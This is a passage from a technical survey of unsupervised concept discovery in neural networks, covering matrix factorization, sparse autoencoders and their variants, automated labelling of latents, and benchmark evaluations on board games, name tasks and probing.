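PCA can also miss a concept that never varies, such as a dog's head that appears in every image of a set, because it adds nothing to the variance. Fel and colleagues preferred NMF as a compromise.

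They separated the search for concepts from the question of whether the network uses them. Grass may help to rebuild the activations for a photograph of a St. Bernard without affecting the decision that it shows a St. Bernard. In the layer just before the output, the effect is easy to calculate because the class score is a weighted sum of the activations. If w is the list of weights for the class, then:

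contribution of concept i = zᵢ × (dᵢ · w)

Here dᵢ is atom i, and zᵢ is the amount of it in the code. Fel and colleagues proved that any importance measure that ranks concepts by this contribution is optimal when researchers test it by removing or adding concepts in order of importance. There is no such guarantee for earlier layers, because the rest of the network after them is nonlinear.

### Labelled methods in the same form

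Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, extended the common form to concept bottleneck models. These networks first predict a list of named concepts, such as "striped" or "has wings", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. Each concept has its own weights on the activation vector, like a probe. The paper treats these weights as the atoms of a dictionary and the predicted concept strengths as its codes. Basic concept bottleneck models learn the dictionary from labels for each concept, whereas unsupervised methods learn it by minimising reconstruction error.

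They compare dictionaries by their concept cones. A dictionary's cone contains every vector that its atoms can produce in non-negative amounts:

cone of D = all vectors α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α_c d_c, where no α is negative

The cone of "red" and "green" in our example is the 120-degree wedge between them. The idea of a cone doesn't quite fit PCA, because PCA's codes can be negative.

Rocchi and colleagues reasoned that if an unsupervised dictionary has captured the concepts people care about, its cone should contain most of the labelled directions. They tested this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary and compute sparse codes in one pass. Their coverage score measures how much of the labelled directions can be rebuilt from non-negative combinations of the learned atoms.

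The coverage score failed a basic check, because for ResNet50 on ImageNet an untrained autoencoder with random atoms scored 0.87 and a trained one only 0.17. The color example suggests why this can happen. The cone of the three colors is the entire plane, so it contains every direction, including meaningless ones, and random atoms pointing in all directions have a similarly wide cone. Predicting the strengths of the labelled concepts from the autoencoder's codes was a better test, with an R² of 0.71 for the trained autoencoder and 0.32 for the random one.

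The comparison also mixes two kinds of direction, because a bottleneck model learns weights for reading a concept, while a dictionary that rebuilds activations learns directions for writing one. In the earlier example, the weights for reading "beard" were (1, −1). They lie outside the cone of the writing directions for "beard" and "necktie", (1, 0) and (1, 1), since no non-negative mixture of those has a negative second entry. A dictionary that recovered both concepts perfectly would still get a poor coverage score for "beard".

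### Factorizing the MLP activations of language models

In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied the semi-non-negative version to the language models GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each row of A holds the MLP activations for one token. The codes can't be negative, but the atoms can have negative entries, which suits MLPs whose activations can fall below zero. The procedure alternates between updating the dictionary and the codes. It also sets all but the largest entries of each atom to zero, so that each atom involves only a small group of neurons.

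Shafran and colleagues had a language model describe each atom from the texts in which it was most active. The model then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. The score for an atom compares how closely the activations match it in the two sets:

detection score = log(average match in the fitting sentences / average match in the neutral sentences)

If the averages are 0.30 and 0.15, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. In most layers, more than three quarters of the atoms scored above zero, but this is a weak test because it requires only a slightly better match with the fitting sentences. The atoms did about as well as public sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, and better than autoencoders of the same size trained on the same data. However, the researchers had trouble training the latter and think they could be improved.

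To test whether the atoms influence the output, they prompted Gemma and Llama with "I think that" and amplified one atom while the model continued the sentence. They generated eight continuations at each of seven strengths in each direction, or 112 per atom. A language model graded the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept, and only the score at the best setting counted. The atoms scored higher than the autoencoders in every layer tested, and often matched or exceeded the difference of means, which requires sentences with and without the concept.

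The result against a supervised method is encouraging, but the comparison favoured the unsupervised methods. The concepts came from descriptions of directions that those methods had already found, while the supervised method, difference of means, had to learn them from generated sentences. A fairer test would use concepts chosen independently of the methods being compared.

The dictionaries also show how neurons combine. The atoms for the seven days of the week shared a core group of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core group raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Monday raised the score of "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the scores of the other six. The seven concepts that share the core neurons are closely related, unlike the cat faces and car fronts that the best-known polysemantic neuron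 responds to.

These dictionaries had 100 to 400 atoms, far fewer than the neurons in the layers. Shafran and colleagues don't know whether the method would work with thousands of them.

### The argument for dropping labels

The case for finding a network's concepts this way rests on four premises:

1. The linear representation hypothesis holds, so activation vectors are approximately sums of concept directions.
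2. Only a few concepts are active in any one input.
3. Minimizing the reconstruction error while keeping the codes sparse recovers those directions.
4. People can recognize and name the concepts afterwards.

If all four hold, a researcher can find the network's concepts with unlabelled inputs and bring in human judgment only at the end. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, start from the first two premises in their study of DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. They learned 32,000 atoms for a 768-dimensional layer and, using at most eight for each image patch, explained more than 88% of the variance in the activations.

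The premises can fail separately. Premise 1 fails when representing a concept takes a plane or a curve. The method may still reconstruct the activations well by covering the curve with many atoms. Premise 2 fails for information that is present in every input. In DINOv2, for example, a few atoms encode a patch's position and are active almost everywhere.

The argument depends most on premise 3. It holds exactly in the color example, but that example has no noise, the right number of atoms, and inputs that show each color by itself. None of these conditions is guaranteed in a real layer, and different dictionaries may reconstruct its activations equally well. Even if we recover the right directions, premise 4 can fail because a network may have learned concepts that people have no word for.

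Directions can be found without either labels or reconstruction, so a failure of premise 3 would not by itself mean that labels are needed. Doumanoglou and colleagues use a clustering method that doesn't try to reconstruct the activations, and they report that its directions often score substantially better than those from PCA and NMF on measures of interpretability.

The search uses no concept labels, because its objective contains only A, Z and D, and A depends only on the network and its inputs. People still influence the result by choosing the inputs, the layer, the number of atoms and the degree of sparsity. ACE also requires labels showing which images belong to a class, but CRAFT uses the network's own predictions instead.

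Doing without labels and using more atoms than neurons are separate decisions, though accounts of this research sometimes conflate them. Superposition is a reason to use more atoms, because if a layer with d neurons stores more than d concepts, a dictionary with d atoms can't give each concept its own direction. But it is no reason to avoid labels. A researcher with enough labelled examples could train a probe for each of 10,000 concepts in a layer with 1,000 neurons, and unsupervised methods would be just as useful in a layer with a separate neuron for every concept.

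ACE found concepts without labels in 2019, three years before *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its motivation was that people can otherwise test only the concepts they have already thought of and labelled. The factorizations in ACE, ICE and CRAFT were small, with at most a few dozen atoms per class, and they become overcomplete only if one pools the dictionaries for all classes. Pooling ten concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 10,000 atoms for the 2,048 channels of ResNet50's last convolutional layer, although many of them might be near-duplicates. *Toy Models of Superposition* added a reason to learn a single large dictionary for the whole layer.

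## Sparse autoencoders

Before *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) had already learned a large dictionary for a transformer in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They pooled the 768-dimensional token vectors from all 12 layers of BERT and fitted a single dictionary with sparse, non-negative codes. They reasoned that each block adds to the output of earlier blocks, so a direction from an early layer should still be present in later layers.

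One of their atoms responded to "left" as a verb, as in "the mob eventually left". In the earliest layer, it was just as active for other uses of the word. By layer 4, a classifier that used only this atom identified the verbs with an F1 score (which penalizes both false alarms and misses) of 96.5%. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3%. Labels were used to fit the classifier but not to find the atom. Another atom responded to measurements followed by a conversion in parentheses, a pattern that few people would have thought to label.

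Their codes were slow to compute because an optimizer ran for 1,000 steps on each batch of token vectors, although 300 were usually enough. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces this search with a formula that estimates the code in a single step.

### How an SAE works

An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer, separate from the network under study. The researcher runs a large collection of text or images through the original network, records the activation vectors of one layer, and trains the SAE to reproduce them. Each unit in the SAE's hidden layer is a latent. For an activation vector a, latent i computes the amount

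zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (a − b) + eᵢ)

and the SAE rebuilds the vector as

â = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c

Here wᵢ holds the latent's reading weights, dᵢ is its atom, and b is an offset that both steps share. The bias eᵢ acts as a threshold when it is negative. Training adjusts all of these to minimize

loss = |a − â|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_c)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the penalty from sparse coding. The atoms have a fixed length of 1 because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the atoms longer and the codes smaller.

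The layer that stores three colors in two neurons gives a small example. Suppose the SAE has learned the correct color directions and uses them as both atoms and reading weights. Let b be zero, every eᵢ be −0.2 and λ be 0.4. The input is red at strength 2, so its activation vector is (2, 0).

| Latent | Atom | Reading | After adding the bias | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
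| Green | (−0.5, 0.87) | −1 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Blue | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1 | −1.2 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 1.8 × (1, 0) = (1.8, 0). The squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, for a total loss of 0.76. Training repeats this calculation for millions or billions of activation vectors and adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce the loss.

An SAE's reading weights can also differ from its atoms. In the earlier example, the best weights for reading "beard" were (1, −1), but the network wrote "beard" along (1, 0). An SAE can learn both directions only if its reading weights are not forced to equal its atoms.

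### What a single pass gives up

Finding the best sparse code for a given dictionary is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. An SAE only estimates the code, and its estimate can be inaccurate even when every atom in the dictionary is correct.

If we set the biases in the color example to zero, the SAE becomes the earlier ReLU readout. When red and green appear together, giving the activation vector (0.5, 0.87), it recovers each at only half strength. Different reading weights can't fully solve this. To recover red correctly at every strength when it appears alone, the red latent needs a weight of 1 on neuron 1 and no bias. Its weight on neuron 2 would then have to be 0.58 to recover red correctly alongside green, but −0.58 to do so alongside blue.

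A search can handle both mixtures. For red and green, it can choose red first, subtract red's contribution, choose green as the best match for the remainder, and refit both amounts. This gives the correct code of 1 red and 1 green.

Bricken and colleagues tried several classic search methods before choosing the weaker SAE, partly because SAEs scale easily to very large datasets. They also worried that a search might be strong enough to recover concepts from the activations that the network itself can't access. An SAE latent computes a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear function, much like an MLP neuron, so the network could plausibly detect whatever a latent detects. This argument is less decisive for networks with many later layers, which together can compute more than a single pass through an SAE can.

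In *DB-KSVD* (2025), Valentin, Katz and colleagues at Stanford and Waymo tested how much the simple encoder limits performance. They adapted K-SVD, the alternating procedure from signal processing, to millions of activation vectors. Their version calculates the dot products between atoms once and reuses them throughout the search, updates many atoms in parallel, and processes the data in batches. It took about 8 minutes to learn 4,096 atoms from 2.6 million activation vectors of Gemma-2-2B, using at most 20 atoms per vector. They estimate that a basic implementation of K-SVD would have taken more than 30 days.

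DB-KSVD was tested on six measures from SAEBench, a standard set of tests. It beat the original type of SAE on almost all of them and was generally competitive with newer types. The main exception was that a language model could describe its atoms less well. On vectors from the image network DINOv2-B, DB-KSVD explained 82% of the variance, compared with 79% for an SAE, but the best single SAE latents predicted labelled classes with 93% accuracy, compared with 89% for DB-KSVD.

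Valentin and colleagues suggest that both methods may score close to the best possible for this problem. If so, the one-pass encoder loses little performance in practice, at least on these measures. But similar scores don't show that the two methods found the same atoms.

There is also a known condition under which a search is guaranteed to recover the correct code for a given dictionary:

number of active atoms < ½ × (1 + 1/μ)

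Here μ is the largest dot product, ignoring signs, between any two atoms. With 4,096 atoms in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, μ can't be smaller than about 0.014, so the guarantee covers at most 36 active atoms. The actual DB-KSVD dictionaries contained atoms that pointed in almost the same direction, so μ is close to 1 and the guarantee covers only one active atom. A search may still succeed with more.

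### Testing SAEs on known directions

Nobody knows the correct directions in a trained network in advance, so in 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge began with artificial data in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated activation vectors from twice as many directions as dimensions. Some directions were active more often than others, and some tended to be active together.

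The researchers scored each SAE by finding the most similar atom for each true direction and averaging the cosine similarities. With a suitable penalty, the SAE recovered almost all the directions, even with up to eight times as many latents as true directions. They hadn't been sure this would work, because an SAE might have found other directions that reconstructed the data well. This did happen when the penalty was too low.

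The results were much less clear when they applied the method to the MLP activations of a small language model. Dictionaries of different sizes often contained different atoms. Even the largest dictionaries had no unused latents, which the researchers took as very weak evidence that the model represented more than 100,000 concepts. One researcher later regretted publishing this number because many people read too much into it, and they strongly suspected the SAEs hadn't been trained for long enough.

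### The 2023 experiments

Two teams then applied SAEs to language models and reported more convincing results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues mainly studied the residual streams of two Pythia models, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Their main comparison used a dictionary with twice as many latents as the stream had dimensions. They scored 150 latents per layer by how well a language model could predict each latent's activations from a short description.

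The latents scored higher than the stream's own coordinates, random directions and PCA directions. In the early layers they also beat independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions. By layer 4 the two were about equal, and in the final layer the SAE had little advantage over any of the alternatives. The first five latents in one layer scored only between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

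This comparison is weak evidence against neurons, because the axes of the residual stream are mostly arbitrary. Cunningham and colleagues found these axes no more interpretable than random directions. They also found that dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones, so the advantage didn't depend on an overcomplete dictionary.

To test whether the model used the directions, they gave it sentences in which it had to work out who was receiving something. They then replaced the values of some latents with those from a similar sentence about a different person. They needed to replace fewer latents than PCA directions to change the model's answer by a given amount. But the SAE also lost important information. When its reconstructions replaced the activations in one layer of the smaller model, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity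 of 25 means that the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.

The method worked less well on MLP activations. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active often enough to be interpreted, so there were fewer usable latents than neurons.

Bricken and colleagues provided a better comparison with neurons because they studied the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer, where the 512 neurons form a privileged basis. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on one with 4,096 latents. In the human rating where the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, the median latent scored 12. The rater was one of the researchers but didn't know whether each example came from a latent or a neuron. The examples covered the full range of activation strengths, which makes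 this stronger evidence than a test using only the examples with the strongest activations.

The difference between latents and neurons was smaller in an automated test. A language model read a description of a latent or neuron, then judged whether that latent or neuron would make a particular token more likely to come next. The model was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

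One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. This share was 98% for strong activations and 25% for the weakest ones, so weak activations were much less reliable signs of Arabic script. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The neuron that most closely tracked the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and 27 neurons had a weight of at least 0.1 in the latent's atom. A researcher who looked only at single neurons would probably have missed this concept.

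Bricken and colleagues also replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. This increased the prediction loss by 21% of the increase caused by setting all the activations to zero, so by this measure the SAE recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution.

This measure can be misleading for larger models, because setting the residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on GPT-4's residual stream that scored 98.2% on the same kind of measure. But when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute.

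### Fixing faults in the original design

The sparsity penalty makes SAEs underestimate how strongly a concept is present, a problem called shrinkage. In the color example, the red latent gave 1.8 for an input of strength 2. A code of 2 would reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the penalty would bring its total loss to 0.80, compared with 0.76 for a code of 1.8. For a single concept, the loss is lowest when the code equals the true strength minus λ/2, which is 1.8 here.

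Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the choice of latents from the estimate of their strengths. The equations in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) give each latent two readings:

gate: gᵢ = wᵢ · (a − b) + eᵢ

amount: mᵢ = ReLU(vᵢ · (a − b) + rᵢ)

code: zᵢ = mᵢ if gᵢ is positive, and 0 otherwise

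The sparsity penalty applies only to the gates, so it no longer pushes the amounts down. An on-off switch gives training no signal for improving the gates, so an additional loss term trains them to reconstruct the activation vector on their own. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that this design solved shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents for a similar reconstruction error.

JumpReLU, a later design from Google DeepMind, achieves a similar separation with one reading per latent. It keeps readings above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a reading of 2 stays at 2 and a reading of 0.3 becomes 0. Training penalizes the number of active latents instead of their total strength.

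Another difficulty is that λ controls sparsity only indirectly, so a researcher who wants about 50 active latents per input has to try several values and count the active latents each time. Gao and colleagues instead used TopK, an older method that keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents directly and, because it needs no penalty, avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes.

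TopK uses k latents for every input, however complex the input is. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in 2024, lets the number vary between inputs by choosing the largest readings across a whole batch. Suppose k is 2 and a batch contains two inputs, one with readings of 1.9, 1.2 and 0.9 and the other with 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK would keep two readings from each input, while BatchTopK would keep the four largest overall, giving the first input three latents and the second one.

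SAEs can also waste much of their capacity on dead latents, which stop responding to any input during training. A latent whose output is always zero normally receives no signal that could change its weights, so it stays dead. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it hadn't been active in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their SAEs died.

Two changes reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents. They started training with each latent's reading weights aligned with its atom, and they added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active latents miss.

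Replacing the one-pass encoder with a search can also help. Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2025), in *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, compared the two approaches on an image network for cell microscopy. TopK left 7,640 of 8,192 latents dead or almost never active, compared with 55 for a search that repeatedly subtracts the atoms it has already chosen. This search lets an atom receive updates whenever it matches part of an input that the earlier atoms didn't explain. The atoms learned with the search included one for long, spindle-shaped cells and another for densely packed cells.

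A standard SAE treats all reconstruction errors of the same size as equally bad, even if some affect the network's output much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues suggested training an SAE to preserve the model's output instead. Braun and colleagues did this in 2024 with end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to keep the model's predictions the same when the SAE's reconstructions replace the model's activations. In one comparison, a standard SAE had 593 latents close to a single direction that barely affected the output, while an SAE trained to preserve the output had only 2.

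### Larger dictionaries

SAEs grew quickly in 2024. Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Anthropic trained one with 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, but only about 12 million of them were alive. The same year, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, so outside researchers could use SAEs without training their own. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covered Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

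Researchers choose the number of latents before training, so none of these numbers is a count of the concepts in a network. A larger dictionary often divides a concept more finely. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, they found three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes readable text. With 16,384, they found many more.

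A larger dictionary can still be incomplete. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of London's boroughs, but they found latents for only about 60% of them in the 34-million-latent dictionary.

Reconstruction error doesn't show the right dictionary size either. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 SAEs. With 32 active latents per token, it predicts that the error falls smoothly as the number of latents grows, with no sudden change that might mark the true number of concepts. The error levels off at about 20% of the error from always predicting the average activation vector, and each doubling of the number of latents removes about 11% of the error above that level. The error that remains could mean that some of the activations are noise or have a structure that sparse directions don't capture.

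An SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly with just one active latent, because it could have a separate atom for every possible vector. Gao and colleagues point out that such a dictionary would reveal nothing about the structure of the activations.

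## Where human labels return: naming and checking the directions

The case for finding concepts without labels also depends on its fourth premise, that people can name the directions afterwards. Dictionary learning finds directions without the labels a probe needs, but it returns a numbered list of atoms, and nothing in the list indicates that atom 4,211 has to do with French. Somebody still has to describe the atoms, pick the relevant one, and test whether it responds to French text or just to accented letters. These steps require a person, or a language model that learned from human writing, to judge what a set of inputs has in common.

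Human judgment also enters when researchers choose and prepare the data. In cell microscopy, for example, images differ most in ways that occur in every experiment, such as the stage of the cell cycle. Donhauser and colleagues were looking for the effects of genetic changes, so they measured how untreated cells vary and scaled those directions down before learning the dictionary. They didn't label any concepts, but they did decide which differences were uninteresting, and they call this step "a form of weak supervision".

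### Describing a latent and scoring the description

An SAE can have millions of latents, far too many for people to describe by hand. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey the automated methods. Most of them follow a procedure that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023 for neurons:

1. Run a large collection of text through the network and collect the passages on which the latent is most active.
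2. Show these passages to a language model and ask it for a short description of what they share.
3. Give only the description to a language model and have it predict the latent's activations on new text.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Suppose a latent's strongest examples are all English sentences about dogs, and the language model describes the latent as "dogs". We test this description and a broader one on six new passages. For simplicity, the prediction is 8 if a passage fits the description and 0 if it doesn't.

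| New passage | Real activation | Predicted from "dogs" | Predicted from "pets, in English" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrier chasing a ball | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A spaniel at the vet | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A cat on a windowsill | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| A hamster in its cage | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| A poodle, described in French | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| A recipe for onion soup | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.41 for "dogs" and 0.87 for "pets, in English". If we had tested only the terrier, the spaniel and the recipe, both descriptions would have scored 1. Strong examples and unrelated text can't distinguish the two descriptions, because their predictions differ on passages where the latent activates weakly or unexpectedly doesn't activate.

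Some researchers measure these two kinds of error separately. The label "dogs" fits two of the four passages that activate the latent, so its coverage is 1/2. It fits three passages in total, two of which activate the latent, so its purity is 2/3.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a real case like the French poodle. One latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B was automatically described as responding to mentions of living rooms. It distinguished English sentences containing "living room" from other sentences with an AUC of 0.99. (The AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. Another latent identified Italian items with an AUC of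 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

When OpenAI applied the procedure to GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of its 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8. A low score can mean that the unit has no simple meaning, that the description is poor, or that the language model making the predictions is weak. Even a high score shows only that the description predicts when the unit is active. Feldhus and Kopf therefore consider it more rigorous to intervene by amplifying the unit and checking whether the output changes as the description suggests.

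### Matching image directions to words

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) uses CLIP, the system with the "Spider-Man" neuron, as a shortcut for naming concepts in images. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures with accompanying text so that a picture and a matching text have similar vectors. The method trains an SAE on CLIP's image vectors without labels, then names the SAE's atoms by comparing them with CLIP's vectors for the words in a large vocabulary.

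Suppose an atom is (0.6, 0.8), the vector for "dog" is (0.8, 0.6) and the vector for "sofa" is (1, 0). The atom's cosine similarity is 0.96 with "dog" and 0.60 with "sofa", so it is named "dog". If "dog" were missing from the vocabulary, the atom might be named "sofa". Some word is always closest, even when none fits, so a name is informative only if the similarity is high.

This method needs no labels for individual concepts, but CLIP itself was trained on pictures to which people had attached text. Donhauser and colleagues point out that most successes of dictionary learning come from networks trained on text or on images paired with text, in domains that people already understand well. Their own network was trained only on microscope images, so there was no text to match, and biologists inspected the images for individual atoms instead. Some atoms had simple explanations, such as dead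 cells or light leaking into the microscope, and others corresponded to cell shapes and types. The researchers then checked the codes against labelled tasks, such as distinguishing 23 types of cell. Naming can therefore work without text, but it may require experts, and any patterns they don't recognize will remain unnamed.

### Tests on board games

Our descriptions of the latents we examine can all be accurate even if the dictionary lacks most of the network's concepts. To measure what is missing, we need a list of what the dictionary should contain. We can make such a list for board games, because the moves determine the position of every piece.

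*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* used two small transformers from earlier studies. One was trained to predict the next move in 16 million human chess games, and the other in 20 million random Othello games. The chess model was given only lists of moves, never a board, yet 99.8% of the moves it predicted were legal. The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and checked them against a list of properties such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 such properties, one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece.

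They used two measures, both based on the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Coverage takes the F1 score of the best single latent for each property and averages these scores over all properties. Board reconstruction can combine several latents. For each property, the researchers collected every latent whose activation coincided with the property at least 95% of the time, and predicted the property whenever any of those latents was active. They then compared the predicted boards with the real ones in 1,000 new games.

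| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Best SAEs, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Labelled linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs did far better on the trained networks than on the random ones, so they had captured something that the networks learned. The probes could read nearly all of the board along single directions, but the SAEs did not have one latent for each of those directions.

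Coverage can be much lower than reconstruction when several latents split one concept between them. Suppose there is a knight on f3 in 100 positions, and three latents respond to it, each in a different 30 of those positions and nowhere else. Each latent has an F1 score of 60/(60 + 70) = 0.46. Together they catch 90 of the 100 knights, for a score of 180/(180 + 10) = 0.95. A researcher looking for a single knight latent would find only latents that each catch 30 knights, even though the dictionary as a whole catches most of them. Reconstruction also relies on labels, because the researchers used known boards to decide which latents to combine.

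SAEs with 8,192 latents did better on both measures than SAEs with 4,096, although the usual reconstruction and sparsity metrics showed no difference. Without the list of properties, a researcher would have had no reason to prefer the larger SAEs.

People still chose the list, so a latent for a strategic idea not on it would get no credit. The low coverage may also partly reflect the use of board games. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that many more concepts are active at once in an Othello model than in language models, which should be harder to handle with sparse methods.

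### A test on names in sentences

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) runs a similar test on a language model. GPT-2 Small can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved and the information they carry: the repeated name, the other name, and the order in which the two names appear.

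Makelov and colleagues used labels for these three attributes to build a reference dictionary. The atom for a value, such as "the other name is Mary", is a difference of averages:

atom for Mary = (mean activation when the other name is Mary) − (mean activation over all sentences)

To change Mary to Anna in the model's activations, they subtracted the atom for Mary and added the atom for Anna. They then compared the model's predictions after this edit with its predictions when they inserted activations from a real sentence about Anna. Across the attributes and groups of heads they tested, the two predictions agreed more than 80% of the time. This agreement shows that a good sparse dictionary exists for the task, so if SAEs do poorly, the reason can't simply be that the model stores the information in some other form.

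They then trained SAEs on the same attention heads. To avoid penalizing SAEs for using different concepts, they let an algorithm choose which latents to change in each sentence, regardless of what those latents meant. With SAEs trained on sentences from the task, these edits could change the order of the names but could change the other name only slightly, even when the algorithm changed more latents than the reference needed. With SAEs trained on general web text, the algorithm often had to change 32 or more latents to have a clear effect. On this test, these SAEs did no better than SAEs trained on the task sentences with fixed, random atoms.

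Even so, many latents in both kinds of SAE had a clear interpretation, such as a particular name in a particular position. Interpretable latents were therefore a poor guide to how well the dictionary could be used to control the model.

An SAE can miss a concept that the network relies on. One attention head used both names, but the SAEs found latents for many values of the other name and few values of the repeated name. The reference atoms for the repeated name were slightly shorter than those for the other name. When Makelov and colleagues weakened the other name's signal, the SAEs found more latents for the repeated name. An SAE reduces its error most by reconstructing large contributions, so it can miss slightly smaller ones. The researchers did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better training might narrow the gap.

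### Do SAEs help with practical tasks?

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs improve probes. An SAE's codes can't contain more information about a concept than the activations they come from, so there is little reason to expect an advantage with plenty of clean data. But choosing among latents that already correspond to concepts might help when data is scarce.

They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For the SAE probes, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then fitted a linear classifier to those latents. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied directly to the model's activations.

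To avoid choosing the best method after seeing the test results, they imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on separate test data. With ample, balanced data, the practitioner chose SAE probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also brought no average improvement with as few as two training examples or when one class made up only 5% of the data. They also flipped up to half of the training labels and compared an SAE probe directly with ordinary logistic regression. The SAE probe again had no advantage. When the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, as with the French living rooms, SAE probes often did worse.

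*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model toward them. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE latents, with 500 for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote texts that expressed each concept. For steering, another language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, fluency and following the instruction. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

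| Method | What labelled examples were for | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latent with the matching description | Nothing | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best fits the examples | Selecting the latent | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Difference of means | Finding the direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Finding the direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | Nothing | 0.929 | 0.894 |

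The first two rows use the same dictionary. The concepts came from descriptions of its latents, so accurate descriptions should have made the first score high. Selecting latents with labelled examples instead closed about nine tenths of the gap between that score and the difference of means' score. Most of the SAEs' deficit in detection therefore came from matching latents to names rather than from a shortage of useful directions. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic descriptions, which often concern particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

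Better selection did not improve steering, however. The linear probe was excellent at detection but even worse than the SAEs at steering. This fits the earlier distinction between directions for reading a concept and directions for writing it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better steering from SAEs by using more human labels. The labels were the tags people attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and found the tag that this share predicted best. They removed rare tags, and latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs for each site.

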